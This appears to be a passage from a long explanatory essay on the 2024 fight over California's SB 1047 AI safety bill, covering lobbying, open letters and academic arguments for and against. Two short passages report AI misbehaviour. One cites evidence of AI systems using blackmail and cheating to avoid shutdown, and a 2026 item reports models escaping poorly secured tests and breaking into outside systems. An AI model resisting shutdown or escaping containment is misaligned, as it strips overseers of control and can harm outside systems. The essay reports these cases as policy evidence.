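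The AI Alliance asked Wiener to make the exemption workable, to limit developers' duties to models they controlled, and to add exceptions for open-source releases throughout the bill. Wiener did limit key duties to models under the developer's control, but the Alliance still called for a veto, which it said would allow "a more balanced approach" (AI Alliance). Its members included IBM and Meta, so Meta opposed the bill through the Alliance as well as in its own letters.

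Context Fund, a small organization speaking for start-ups and researchers, had gone further and proposed a different law. In *Alternative to SB 1047* (2024), its founder, Chris Lengerich, suggested that companies should publish information about their powerful models, much as public companies file reports for investors. Companies deploying AI on a large scale would also have to make their services work together through open protocols. He offered to help draft the legislation. His plan would have made it easier to hold companies to account and easier for new ones to compete, but it left out SB 1047's duty to take precautions against a catastrophe. By late August, Context Fund was also asking for a veto.

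Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, criticized the bill more mildly. It wrote to Wiener with Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and the research group EleutherAI, and Mozilla praised his team for its "open and constructive dialogue". After the August amendments, it still objected that a new board would oversee the computing thresholds with no obligation to update them as AI proved safe. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla asked Newsom to consider the harm to open source and look for alternatives, but its closing request did not use the word "veto".

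Other organizers had wanted to stop the bill from the start. The newsletter From the New World told readers that SB 1047 would "intentionally destroy" the start-up and open-source communities, and celebrated when Y Combinator, the AI Alliance and Andreessen Horowitz joined the opposition. Several academics wrote their own letters defending open models.

### Three letters, from amendment to veto

Trade associations and think tanks did much of the routine work of opposing the bill, such as raising objections at hearings and collecting signatures. CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, led the business coalition, while TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed the bill on behalf of the technology industry. Chamber of Progress started an online petition in June and warned on its campaign page that perjury carried up to four years in prison.

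National business groups also wrote to Newsom. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) said that nearly a third of California's small businesses already used AI, but gave no estimate of how many depended on models the bill would cover. The National Venture Capital Association asked for a veto on behalf of hundreds of investment firms and portfolio companies (NVCA, 2024). Its president, Bobby Franklin, argued that the bill would drive investment out of California and stop companies there from building AI that could protect people against dangerous models developed elsewhere.

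Three letters show how the opponents' demands changed over the summer. A group of mostly think tanks sent the earliest, which the International Center for Law & Economics and the R Street Institute posted online. It is undated, but the signers discussed the $100 million threshold and the Frontier Model Division, so they probably wrote it around June. Eight organizations signed a joint letter to Newsom (NetChoice, 2024), which Chamber of Progress announced on August 28 in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). A grassroots petition, *Open Letter*, headed "Please Veto Senate Bill 1047", was collecting signatures in September.

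| | Early coalition letter | August joint letter | "Please Veto" letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to | Wiener and the legislature | Newsom | Newsom |
| Signers | Ten people, nearly all from think tanks and advocacy groups | Eight business, technology and policy organizations | About 224 individuals by mid-September |
| Request | Make substantial changes or withdraw the bill | Veto | Veto |
| Main objection | Impossible guarantees, high costs and harm to open source | The bill regulates development instead of misuse | Harm to open source, investment and small businesses |

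The early coalition's signers included people from the Abundance Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the lobbying arm of ALEC, a conservative network of state legislators. Some of their four detailed complaints were useful. For example, they pointed out that the exact cost of a training run is hard to determine, and that the Frontier Model Division might have to inspect companies' accounts to find it. They were less accurate in their first complaint, which was that the limited duty exemption would force developers to "guarantee" in advance that nobody could misuse a model. The exemption was a way to avoid most of the bill's duties, and a developer who did not qualify could still train the model and take precautions.

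By the time the joint letter came out, the August amendments had lowered the standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The eight organizations acknowledged that the bill's supporters had adopted amendments "in good faith", but said these could not fix the "fundamental problem" that the bill regulated how developers made models. One new complaint was that the bill relied on the "average market prices" of cloud computing, although large customers negotiate private discounts. Another was that CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, had shrunk to a feasibility study.

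R Street, a free-market think tank, was the only organization represented on both letters. Its continued opposition makes sense if it objected to regulating model development at all, as the August letter said. Groups with that view may have offered amendments earlier in the summer to limit the damage, without promising to support an amended bill. Timing also mattered, because the joint letter appeared on the day the Assembly voted, when a veto was the only thing left to ask Newsom for.

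The joint letter's weakest passage was about the danger of AI. Its signers called mass-casualty harms "entirely theoretical" and cited research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. Even if that is right, it does not address the main risk the bill targeted, that a person might use a model to build a weapon. As the signers said, nobody had yet caused such a disaster with AI, but the bill was meant to prevent the first one.

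The "Please Veto" letter was much shorter and left most of the arguments to messages that signers could attach. Its list had 228 entries, but at least four people appeared twice. The first three signers were computer scientists from the University of California, Berkeley, and roughly a third of all signers gave their title as founder or chief executive. Signers typed in their own affiliations, which were not always complete. Yann LeCun, for instance, signed as a professor at New York University, although he was also Meta's chief AI scientist.

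It was grassroots in that most signers seem to have been individual founders, engineers and researchers, but it was not independent of the organized campaign. At least five of the ten people on the early coalition letter signed it, as did Lengerich, three people from Andreessen Horowitz and a director at Chamber of Progress. Some companies also signed up groups of staff, including seven people from Black Forest Labs, which makes image-generating models, and six from Kindo.

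Many of the attached messages just said that the bill would kill innovation. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, wrote that his company had begun moving its offices out of California in response, though by Wiener's account of the bill the move would have achieved nothing. Cole Roberts, who ran a health-care start-up, said his company could not do its work without open-source AI. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made the more original point that companies unsure what a court would consider reasonable care would copy one another's safety practices and avoid trying anything new in case it counted against them. His argument is about safety and does not assume that the catastrophic risks are imaginary. Supporters of the bill could answer that copying the best current practice would be an improvement for the most careless developers.

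### What the large companies said

Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, The Markup reported. Meta wrote to lawmakers and Newsom's staff in June that the proposal "fundamentally misunderstands" the technology, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), which described this as the company's first public comment on state AI regulation. Their formal positions were softer at first. Transformer found that an Assembly committee analysis listed Google as opposed unless amended and Meta as having "concerns", while IBM was fully opposed. OpenAI came out against the bill in August, in a letter that Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, criticized for making few arguments and relying on the opposition of Pelosi and other members of Congress. Anthropic moved closer to supporting the bill. In July it asked for several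 changes, including the removal of the Frontier Model Division, and after the August amendments it wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", without quite endorsing it.

These positions count against the claim that the bill was a plot by big companies to shut out small competitors. Midha called it "blatant regulatory capture", and several signers of the "Please Veto" letter said much the same. Yet Transformer noted in July that no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill. It also found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were either lobbying against it or members of associations that were. Membership is weak evidence of what a company wants, as Transformer acknowledged, and Chamber of Progress says its corporate partners have no vote on its positions. Still, companies that expect to gain from a law do not usually write to legislators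 against it. A more modest version of the complaint is plausible, because large companies can afford more lawyers and a rule can end up protecting them even if they dislike it.

### Paid lobbyists and the investors' own interests

Venture firms used lobbyists as well as public letters. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney to lobby Newsom for a veto, according to The American Prospect, which credited Fast Company with the story. Kinney was close to Newsom, who had caused a national scandal in 2020 by attending Kinney's birthday party at the French Laundry restaurant in breach of the state's COVID rules. Y Combinator also hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom, its first formal lobbying in California.

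Garrison Lovely, the freelance journalist who wrote the Prospect article, was a harsh critic of the campaign and also co-wrote *Lies and deception*. He was right that Andreessen Horowitz had misdescribed the bill. Midha had said that developers would have to prove their models "can’t possibly be used" for dangerous purposes, but the bill required only reasonable assurance and stated that this did not mean certainty. Lovely and his co-author named Timothy Lee and Dean Ball as critics of the bill who argued in good faith.

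Lovely also pointed out that both venture firms owned stakes in OpenAI, and that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Facebook, where its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on the board. The firms therefore did not represent only "Little Tech". Andreessen Horowitz managed investments in nearly 100 AI developers, large and small, so it could have lost money if the bill hurt either group. Martin Casado, another of its partners and a forceful opponent of the bill, said in December 2024, after the veto, "I’m a venture capitalist, so clearly I’ve got a bias," Fortune reported. He also claimed to be tired of investors leading the debate on regulation.

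Andreessen Horowitz's part in the veto is easy to overstate because the firm was so vocal. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the firm got most of the attention on Twitter but was only one of several major opponents, and perhaps not the most politically influential. After the veto, Andreessen thanked Newsom on X for siding with "California Dynamism, economic growth, and freedom to compute", according to Roll Call (2024).

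Both firms kept lobbying in other states. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that they backed an effort in 2025 to persuade Governor Kathy Hochul to veto New York's RAISE Act, but the act became law. Andreessen Horowitz had more success in Washington. By February 2026, its chief lobbyist there, Collin McCune, was regularly the first outsider that senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides called when considering action on AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026).

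## What did the AI scientists who supported the bill argue?

On August 7, 2024, four professors wrote a public letter supporting SB 1047 to Governor Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) argued that the next generation of AI systems could be dangerous enough to need legal safeguards, and that the bill asked very little of the companies building them. The professors were answering some investors who had dismissed the dangers behind the bill as "science fiction scenarios". They shared the letter exclusively with TIME.

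### What each signer brought

Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Yann LeCun of Meta. The three had developed deep learning, the method behind today's large models. Hinton had left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, according to *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025). Because both men signed the letter, opponents could not easily claim that the bill's supporters misunderstood the technology.

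Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and also had experience with regulation. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, he listed five international efforts to govern AI in which he took part, including the drafting of the European Union's AI Act (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*).

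Lawrence Lessig, of Harvard, was the only lawyer among the letter's signers. He founded Creative Commons, which provides free licenses for sharing creative work, and once sat on the board of the Free Software Foundation. His support mattered because opponents said the bill would end open AI development, and few people had defended open code for longer. He was also representing a group of OpenAI whistleblowers, so he had a professional interest in the letter's strong endorsement of the bill's whistleblower protections.

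### The risk from the next generation

The professors wrote that people could misuse AI to attack critical infrastructure or develop dangerous weapons, and that companies were adding to the danger by building autonomous agents, which act without human direction. They acknowledged that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but they were confident that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing. They saw "a real possibility" that some would emerge within years rather than decades.

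The letter cites no studies, so legislators had to take this largely on trust. A year earlier, Russell had given the Senate some evidence, including an experiment with students at MIT in which chatbots took an hour to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, explain how to make them from synthetic DNA and name suppliers unlikely to screen orders. That is alarming, but it doesn't show that a chatbot makes a weapon much easier to build, since much of this information may have been available elsewhere. SB 1047 did not hold developers responsible for harm that someone could have caused just as easily with public information.

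The four also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being held accountable for them. But even if no catastrophe happened and a company owed no damages, it would still have to pay auditors and write safety protocols.

The professors made one prediction that people could check. They wrote that striking out the bill's basic measures would be a "historic mistake", and that this would become more evident within a year, when companies released more capable systems. Eleven months later, in a statement published by Encode AI (2025), Bengio pointed to evidence that AI systems sometimes resorted to blackmail and cheating to avoid being shut down. This supported the professors' claim that developers did not fully control their models. However, no AI system was known to have caused a disaster of the size the bill described, so someone who doubted the danger in August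 2024 could still doubt it a year later.

### Was the bill a "bare minimum"?

The professors called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They noted that it relied on companies to assess their own risks, and did not create a licensing system or require companies to get permission from a government agency before training or releasing a model. It also did not impose strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

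These legal descriptions are accurate, but the professors left out the outside audits and the attorney general's power to sue. Three weeks later, in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) gave the audits and the whistleblower protections as the main reasons for the industry's opposition. He argued that companies already claimed to have safety protocols, and that the bill would let others check whether they followed them.

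Whether a law is the minimum depends on how much risk the public should accept, which is a political question. Russell had earlier set a higher minimum. In 2023 he told the Senate that licensing AI providers was "a prerequisite for effective regulation", and he also wanted a new regulatory agency. He thought licensing need not be a great burden, since some 50,000 new restaurants open in America every year even though each needs about ten permits. SB 1047 did not require licensing, so by Russell's 2023 standard it did less than the minimum, and the letter's praise for the absence of licensing looks like a political compromise.

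The rest of the case was mostly about law and economics. The professors repeated Wiener's replies about the $100 million threshold and companies leaving the state. They said basic safety checks would give the public more confidence in AI. They also said SB 1047 was less restrictive than similar rules in Europe and China, but did not give a comparison. They complained that there were fewer regulations on potentially catastrophic AI than on "sandwich shops or hairdressers". Russell had used the sandwich comparison in the Senate, where he credited it to food safety experts. However, the number of rules does not show how strict they are, and governments have had much longer to write rules for sandwiches.

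### Voluntary promises

In their letter, the professors argued that complying with the bill would not hold large developers back, because these companies had already agreed to take many of its safety measures. They also argued that California could not rely on such promises, because companies had "massive incentives" to break them. These arguments can both be true, because a law enforcing the promises would be expensive for careless companies but add little cost for honest ones. However, the bill's audits and penalties went beyond the promises, so even an honest company would have had some new costs.

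Bengio told TIME that companies would not solve the problem "while locked in their race for market share". In their letter, the professors used Boeing as their main example and wrote that lighter regulation there had led to "horrific" results. This argument is about how businesses behave, and computer scientists have no special authority on that, although Hinton had seen the competition from inside Google.

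They wanted a state law because Congress was gridlocked and the Supreme Court had just ended Chevron deference, the doctrine that courts should generally accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Without that doctrine, federal agencies would find it harder to stretch old laws to cover AI. This made new legislation more useful, but it was not a reason for California in particular to pass it.

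### Lessig on open models

Lessig had already explained why he thought AI models differed from ordinary software. In July 2024 he wrote in *The Economist* that the benefits of releasing an open-weight model had to be weighed against the "enormous risk of misuse", a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* (2024). In an interview with Transformer, *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he compared a dangerous open model to a bomb that its maker gives away and cannot defuse.

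Lessig called the argument that outside inspection makes open models safer "obviously fallacious", saying that nobody had tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country the bomb. His analogy assumes that future models will be about as dangerous as he fears, which open-source developers disputed. He accepted that current models were unlikely to pose a significant risk, and he thought open models might be the only way for people in developing countries to get access to AI. He wanted researchers to find ways to stop users from removing a model's safeguards, and said he might worry less if they succeeded.

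In his August essay, Lessig replied to members of Congress who had said the bill would make developers liable whenever someone misused their models. He pointed out that misuse alone would not make a developer liable, because the bill required only reasonable care. Open-source licenses commonly disclaim liability, but he argued that a license between a developer and a user should not determine what the developer owes to everyone else.

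Lessig was right about the bill's text, but developers still feared being held responsible for modified copies of their models. His argument for the shutdown requirement was more convincing. He compared it to the circuit breakers in an electrical grid and argued that a business building on a model would be safer if someone could stop the model from causing a disaster.

### The wider academic letter

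A larger group of academics wrote to Newsom in the first week of September, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The sponsors later counted "over 70 academic researchers" among the bill's supporters. That seems accurate, since the online copy of the letter, which stayed open to new signers, has 81 names.

| Signers of the September letter | Number out of 81 |
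|---|---|
| Doctoral students | 37 |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 7 |
| Professors, senior researchers and others | 37 |
| Based at UC Berkeley (at any level) | 28 |
| Law professors | 5 |

The four people who wrote the August letter all signed. Most of the others worked in computer science, but the list also includes mathematicians, physicists, statisticians and a doctoral student in civil engineering. Other signers came from Stanford, MIT, Harvard, Princeton and Oxford. Some who lived outside California mentioned a Berkeley doctorate, and one described himself as a "Former California Resident", presumably because the letter was for California's governor.

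Some of the signers belonged to the network that critics of the bill complained about. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, philosophers at Oxford, were among the founders of effective altruism. Anthony Aguirre signed as a physics professor at UC Santa Cruz, although he was also a leader of the Future of Life Institute. But most of the signers were researchers with no obvious financial interest in the bill.

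In *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, Russell, Yu and colleagues (2024) were more cautious about the risks than the four professors had been. They said they disagreed about which dangers were most serious, and that there was "a chance" of increasingly dangerous systems in the next few years. They put more weight on liability, arguing that someone always bears the cost of a disaster and that the law should place it on whoever is best able to prevent one.

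The scientists argued against punishing only the people who misuse AI, as some opponents of the bill wanted. They said the threat of a lawsuit would not deter a terrorist who uses a model to kill thousands of people, but it might lead a developer with something to lose to take precautions.

They were also franker than Lessig about open models. They accepted that the bill might make developers think harder about releasing such models and said that this "would not be a bad thing". They argued that fear of liability would stop a release only if the developer itself thought the risk of catastrophe was too high. This goes too far, since a developer might also fear legal costs or a mistaken verdict. A company that gives a model away also receives only a small part of the model's benefit to others, so liability could stop it from releasing a model that would do more good than harm.

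### Did their expertise settle anything?

Opponents could accept that Hinton and Bengio were brilliant scientists and still question whether this made them good at predicting catastrophes or writing laws. Chamber of Progress' *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024) complained that the bill would make developers write "speculative fiction" about dangers with "no basis in reality". House Science Committee Democrats cited research disputing that language models suddenly gain new abilities as they grow. Eminent scientists also opposed the bill. LeCun had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but disagreed with them about the bill, so having won the prize was not evidence of who was right.

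The supporters had also found AI progress hard to predict themselves. According to Russell's testimony, Hinton once thought that AI as capable as humans was 30 to 50 years away or more, but by 2023 he had cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years. In a statement in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Hinton said that forty years earlier nobody, including himself, would have predicted how far AI would progress.

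Russell treated this uncertainty as a reason to act. He told the Senate that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about Rutherford's speech the next morning and then thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell argued that if experts can be that wrong about what is impossible, it is better to prepare too early than too late.

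This is a good answer to anyone who is sure there is no danger, but it justifies only precautions whose downsides are small compared with the risk. The scientists knew more than most legislators about what future models might do, but they had much less of an advantage in judging the bill's downsides, which many opponents cared about most.

### What they backed in 2025 and 2026

All four signed a letter on April 17, 2025, supporting SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney. Fathom (2025), the nonprofit that published the letter, was co-sponsoring the bill. SB 813 would have let the attorney general accredit private organizations of experts to set safety standards for AI. Developers who chose to join would have received "certain legal protections."

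The four's support for SB 813 is surprising because they had written eight months earlier that voluntary commitments were not enough. Under SB 813, outside experts would have set the standards, which is an improvement on companies' own promises, but companies that did not take part would have had no new duties. The bill also rewarded companies with protection from liability, whereas the September letter had relied on liability to make them careful. The 21 signers nevertheless called SB 813 "the most responsive, well-designed model yet". The veto had probably made the four more willing to accept a weaker bill. Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported that some opponents of the previous year's broader bill supported the narrower, voluntary proposals.

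Hinton and Bengio also endorsed SB 53, Wiener's transparency bill, in July 2025. They asked for much more outside California. In September they joined a call for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that no AI system may cross. In October they and Russell signed a statement demanding a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Russell said this was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a "proposal to require adequate safety measures", according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

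In October 2026, Hinton and Bengio were among about 400 scientists who called for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems capable of cyberattacks (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). By then AI models had escaped from poorly secured tests and broken into outside computer systems, so the scientists could cite real incidents instead of forecasts. LeCun did not sign and argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures. SB 1047 would have required precautions against engineering failures, but only those that created an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

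## Why did other academics oppose the bill?

On August 6, 2024, a day before the four professors published their letter, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li criticized SB 1047 in Fortune magazine. Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress soon sided with her, as Fortune (2024) reported. Andrew Ng argued more broadly that the law should regulate what people do with AI instead of the models. Researchers at Caltech, Stanford, the University of Southern California and seven University of California campuses also signed statements against the bill.

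Li and Ng both said they wanted some regulation of AI. The academics' most common worry was that companies would stop releasing open-weight models, which many university labs depend on.

### Li's article and Bengio's reply

Li led the creation of ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled pictures that helped start the boom in deep learning, and co-directs Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024), she predicted that SB 1047 would harm the public sector, universities and "little tech", which were already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. Yoshua Bengio replied to her in the same magazine on August 15, defending the bill in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024) but hoping that "additional key amendments" would meet some of industry's concerns.

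Li's first objection was that the bill would punish developers when other people misused their models. The original developer would be liable along with the culprit, she wrote, although no developer can predict every use. She was especially concerned that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" would become defensive. Bengio replied that safety rules are normal for potentially dangerous products, such as cars and electrical appliances, and that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million to train.

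Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, responded more directly to Li's wording in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*. He pointed out that the bill required developers to take reasonable safeguards against a few very serious harms, such as mass casualties and large cyberattacks, rather than to predict every use.

The bill's text supports Marcus. According to the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, a developer would owe damages only if its model exceeded both thresholds and materially enabled a catastrophe, and the developer had failed to take reasonable care. A budding coder could never have afforded to train such a model. But the letter describes the amended bill. Li was writing in early August about a stricter version, which would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" against disaster and let the attorney general seek penalties for violations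 that had not yet hurt anyone.

Li's second objection concerned open-source development. She wrote that every model above the threshold would need a "kill switch", and that people would hesitate to build on programs that someone might delete. Bengio answered that developers had to be able to shut down only the models under their control, which the bill's text confirms, and that its drafters had made this exception so open-source developers could comply. Wiener had explained the exception publicly on July 1, but Li's article, published five weeks later, did not mention it.

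A better basis for Li's fear of deletion was the attorney general's power, under the July version, to ask a court to order a model deleted. But Li was writing about the open-source community, and an order against the developer would not have erased copies that other people had already downloaded.

Li and Bengio also disagreed about the risk of open models. Bengio called himself a lifelong supporter of open source but said he did not see it as "an end in itself". He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to make child sexual abuse images. This broke the developer's terms of use, but the developer could no longer take the model back. He admitted that complying with SB 1047 would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024.

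That was a significant concession, because it meant the bill might delay or prevent some open releases. Bengio thought this could be worth it and wanted voters' representatives to decide, instead of "whichever AI company is most reckless or overconfident". Li treated any loss of openness as a cost and did not discuss whether an open model could ever be too dangerous to release. Bengio's example shows that a release is irreversible, but it is poor evidence for this bill, which would have covered no model that existed at the time.

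Li was most alarmed that the bill set an "arbitrary threshold" instead of addressing bias or deepfakes. She described it as a certain amount of computing power *or* a cost of $100 million, but the bill covered only models that exceeded both. Bengio did not respond to her point about bias and deepfakes. Wiener's usual answer, that other bills dealt with such problems, would have applied here too.

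Li and Bengio were partly talking about different things when they discussed the threshold. Li doubted that a model's size showed how much harm it would do, while Bengio valued the threshold because it exempted small companies from the bill. A cost threshold can be a good way to exempt small companies even if it is a poor guide to harm.

### Why university labs wanted open models

Li wrote that the bill would "cripple" academic research, because computer science students study open-weight models and universities already have much less data and computing power than big technology companies. Bengio answered this warning less fully than any other part of her article.

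A researcher who has a model's weights can look inside it, change parts of it, and run the same experiment again years later. With a closed model, the researcher usually sends questions and studies the answers, and the company may alter or withdraw the model mid-project. Few universities could afford to train a comparable model.

The bill would have placed almost no direct duties on university labs. None was training models near the threshold for a covered model, and the final version exempted labs that spent less than $10 million fine-tuning one. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener cited this figure as evidence that he had listened to open-source developers. The danger to universities, as to start-ups, was that Meta or another large developer would stop releasing its models.

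The AI Alliance noted that this would contradict one of the bill's stated purposes, keeping AI innovation accessible to academic researchers and start-ups. Joseph Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in a message attached to the "Please Veto" *Open Letter* that the bill would "kill" the open-source development of models, which he called essential for AI research, "including work on AI safety".

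"Kill" was too strong a word. Labs could have kept every open model they already had, and companies could have continued releasing models below the threshold without new duties. The loss would have grown gradually as the best models became larger. A professor teaching students how language models work might hardly have noticed it for years. It would have mattered much more to researchers studying the dangers of the most capable models, because they cannot learn everything from older and weaker ones. Gonzalez's point about safety research is therefore the most troublesome for the bill's supporters.

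Academics who supported the bill acknowledged in their September letter that many of them used open models every day and could do some kinds of research better with them. But they compared AI to other fields in which researchers sometimes conclude that a project is too risky to pursue, and thought some future models might also be too risky.

Li also worried about models that universities might train one day. She acknowledged that academic models were below the threshold, but said the bill would cover them if governments invested much more in public research. A university would have had to spend over $100 million on a single model to be covered, and Li did not explain why such a model would be safer than a company's. She might have argued that a university would find the paperwork harder to afford.

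Li wanted the government to invest more in AI, but she did not mention that SB 1047 included a plan for one such investment, the CalCompute cluster. Leaving this out makes the bill's effect on universities look worse than it was, although professors had little reason to count on a cluster that the state had not yet funded.

### Ng's case for regulating applications

Ng thought lawmakers should concentrate on harmful applications, because a general-purpose model can help one person study chemistry and another make poison. This argument did not depend on the bill's details. In July he told Fortune that there were "sensible proposals for AI regulations" but that SB 1047 was not one of them. His own suggestions included watermarking AI-generated material, acting against deepfake pornography, and investing in security measures such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a system do something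 harmful.

Amendments could at least partly address Li's complaints about the kill switch and liability. Ng's objection would have required a new bill, because SB 1047 regulated the development of large models and he wanted to regulate applications instead. Surya Ganguli, an associate professor at Stanford who signed the "Please Veto" letter, agreed with Ng and asked Newsom to "regulate use cases".

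Regulating how AI is used works well when a responsible organization, such as a bank or a hospital, is using the model. A regulator can set rules for that organization and fine it for breaking them. This works less well when a criminal uses a model directly, as the academics supporting SB 1047 pointed out.

Ng proposed a ban on deepfake pornography, which would give victims and prosecutors someone to pursue, and watermarks, which can make fake images easier to spot. Neither would do much to stop a terrorist from using a model to design a weapon. He also proposed red teaming, which might help with that because testers can look for dangerous abilities before a company releases a model. Ng evidently saw some value in safety testing, so his disagreement with the bill's supporters was partly about whether the law should require it. His other proposals were also compatible with SB 1047.

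After the veto, Ng published a letter, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, which began "We won!" He wrote that open source had come closer to "a major blow than many people realize" and thanked the experts, engineers and activists who had fought the bill. He also claimed that SB 1047 would have hurt innovation "without making anyone safer". That claim is harder to defend than his case for regulating applications. Even someone who thought the bill too burdensome could expect its whistleblower protections or outside audits to catch an occasional mistake.

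### The university researchers' letters

CalChamber (2024) publicized the researchers' statement on August 9. The signers included professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from the University of California campuses at Berkeley, Davis, Los Angeles, Riverside, San Diego, Santa Barbara and Santa Cruz. The signers CalChamber listed from Stanford and USC were all postdoctoral researchers and graduate students.

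CalChamber did not say how many people signed or name an organizer, so the list of nine institutions is weak evidence of how common this opinion was. A few signers on each campus would have been enough to produce the list, and they spoke for themselves, not for their universities.

The signers opposed the bill outright. They said it would weaken California's position in AI "in the service of questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits", and they gave three main reasons:

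- Companies would release fewer open models, which would hurt research.
- The exceptions for open-weight models in the near term were not enough.
- Nobody could yet forecast AI risks or assess a model's dangerous "capabilities" scientifically.

They wrote before the August amendments, when the bill still included the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury. The amendments reduced some of the legal risk of releasing an open model, but they did less to address the third complaint, because developers would still have had to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

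If scientists have no reliable test for dangerous abilities, a developer may spend a lot on tests and learn very little. Academics who supported the bill answered that large developers had already promised to evaluate their models for severe risks, and that these evaluations should not be optional. This is a fair reply to anyone who wanted to wait for better science before requiring any tests, but it does not show that the tests available in 2024 were reliable.

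CalChamber kept using the statement after the bill had changed. On August 21, two days after legislators added the first amendments to the text, CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) cited the researchers and Li as opponents without mentioning that they had written about an earlier version. Some of them probably still opposed the bill, but the release was not evidence of that.

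Researchers at Caltech wrote their own open letter against SB 1047. Other academics signed the "Please Veto" letter in September, when the bill's text was final. Its first three signatories were Berkeley professors Ion Stoica, Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* had already reported that Stoica, who directs Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, shared Li's concerns.

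Only about 20 of the letter's entries gave a university affiliation, and ten of those were in California. William Wang, a professor at UC Santa Barbara, wrote that the bill would divert resources from teaching and research at the University of California. He did not say how, but he may have been thinking of CalCompute, which the bill's drafters hoped to place at the university.

The academics' letter supporting the bill also had many signers from Berkeley, so people in the same university, and often the same department, disagreed. This may be partly because they worked on different things. Several of the Berkeley supporters studied AI safety, whereas Stoica and Zaharia were known for building open-source software. Neither letter was a survey, so the lists of signers don't show what most AI researchers thought.

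### Should Fortune have mentioned World Labs?

Li had also founded World Labs, an AI start-up. Lovely complained in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who cited Li had mentioned this billion-dollar company or its backing from Andreessen Horowitz.

He was right about the Fortune article, which introduced Li as a computer scientist and the "Godmother of AI" without mentioning World Labs. Fortune was more careful with Bengio's reply, noting that Wiener's office had facilitated it. Readers could therefore see that the bill's author had helped Bengio, but not that Li had a business connection to one of the bill's main opponents. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Fortune (2024) did mention World Labs in the same sentence as Li's opposition, and reported that the company had raised $230 million.

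The bill was unlikely to cover World Labs soon, since the company would have had to spend nearly half of that money on training a single model. Li's interest was mostly indirect, in that her investor was fighting the bill and a young AI company might reasonably fear new regulation. Fortune should have told its readers about this interest, especially as Li was writing on behalf of "little tech" as well as universities.

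The missing disclosure does not show that Andreessen Horowitz asked her to write the article, or that she did not believe it. Her university job gave her an obvious reason to care about academic research. The missing disclosure also does not make her wrong about what the bill required, since anyone could compare her claims with the text. Lovely called her claim about the kill switch false, and the problem with it is that she left out the exception.

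Li's financial interest mattered more for her predictions. Readers couldn't check whether developers would stop sharing their models, so they had to rely on her judgment and needed to know what might have influenced it. The same was true of Dan Hendrycks and his stake in Gray Swan.

Other academics had business interests too. Stoica and Zaharia signed the "Please Veto" letter as Berkeley professors, but they had also co-founded Databricks, a large data and AI company. Many leading AI researchers work in both universities and industry, so an academic title alone is weak evidence that someone is impartial.

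### Li and the governor's expert group

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that Li, a prominent opponent of the bill, would help lead a group of experts to advise the state on new rules. Her co-leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who heads the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley.

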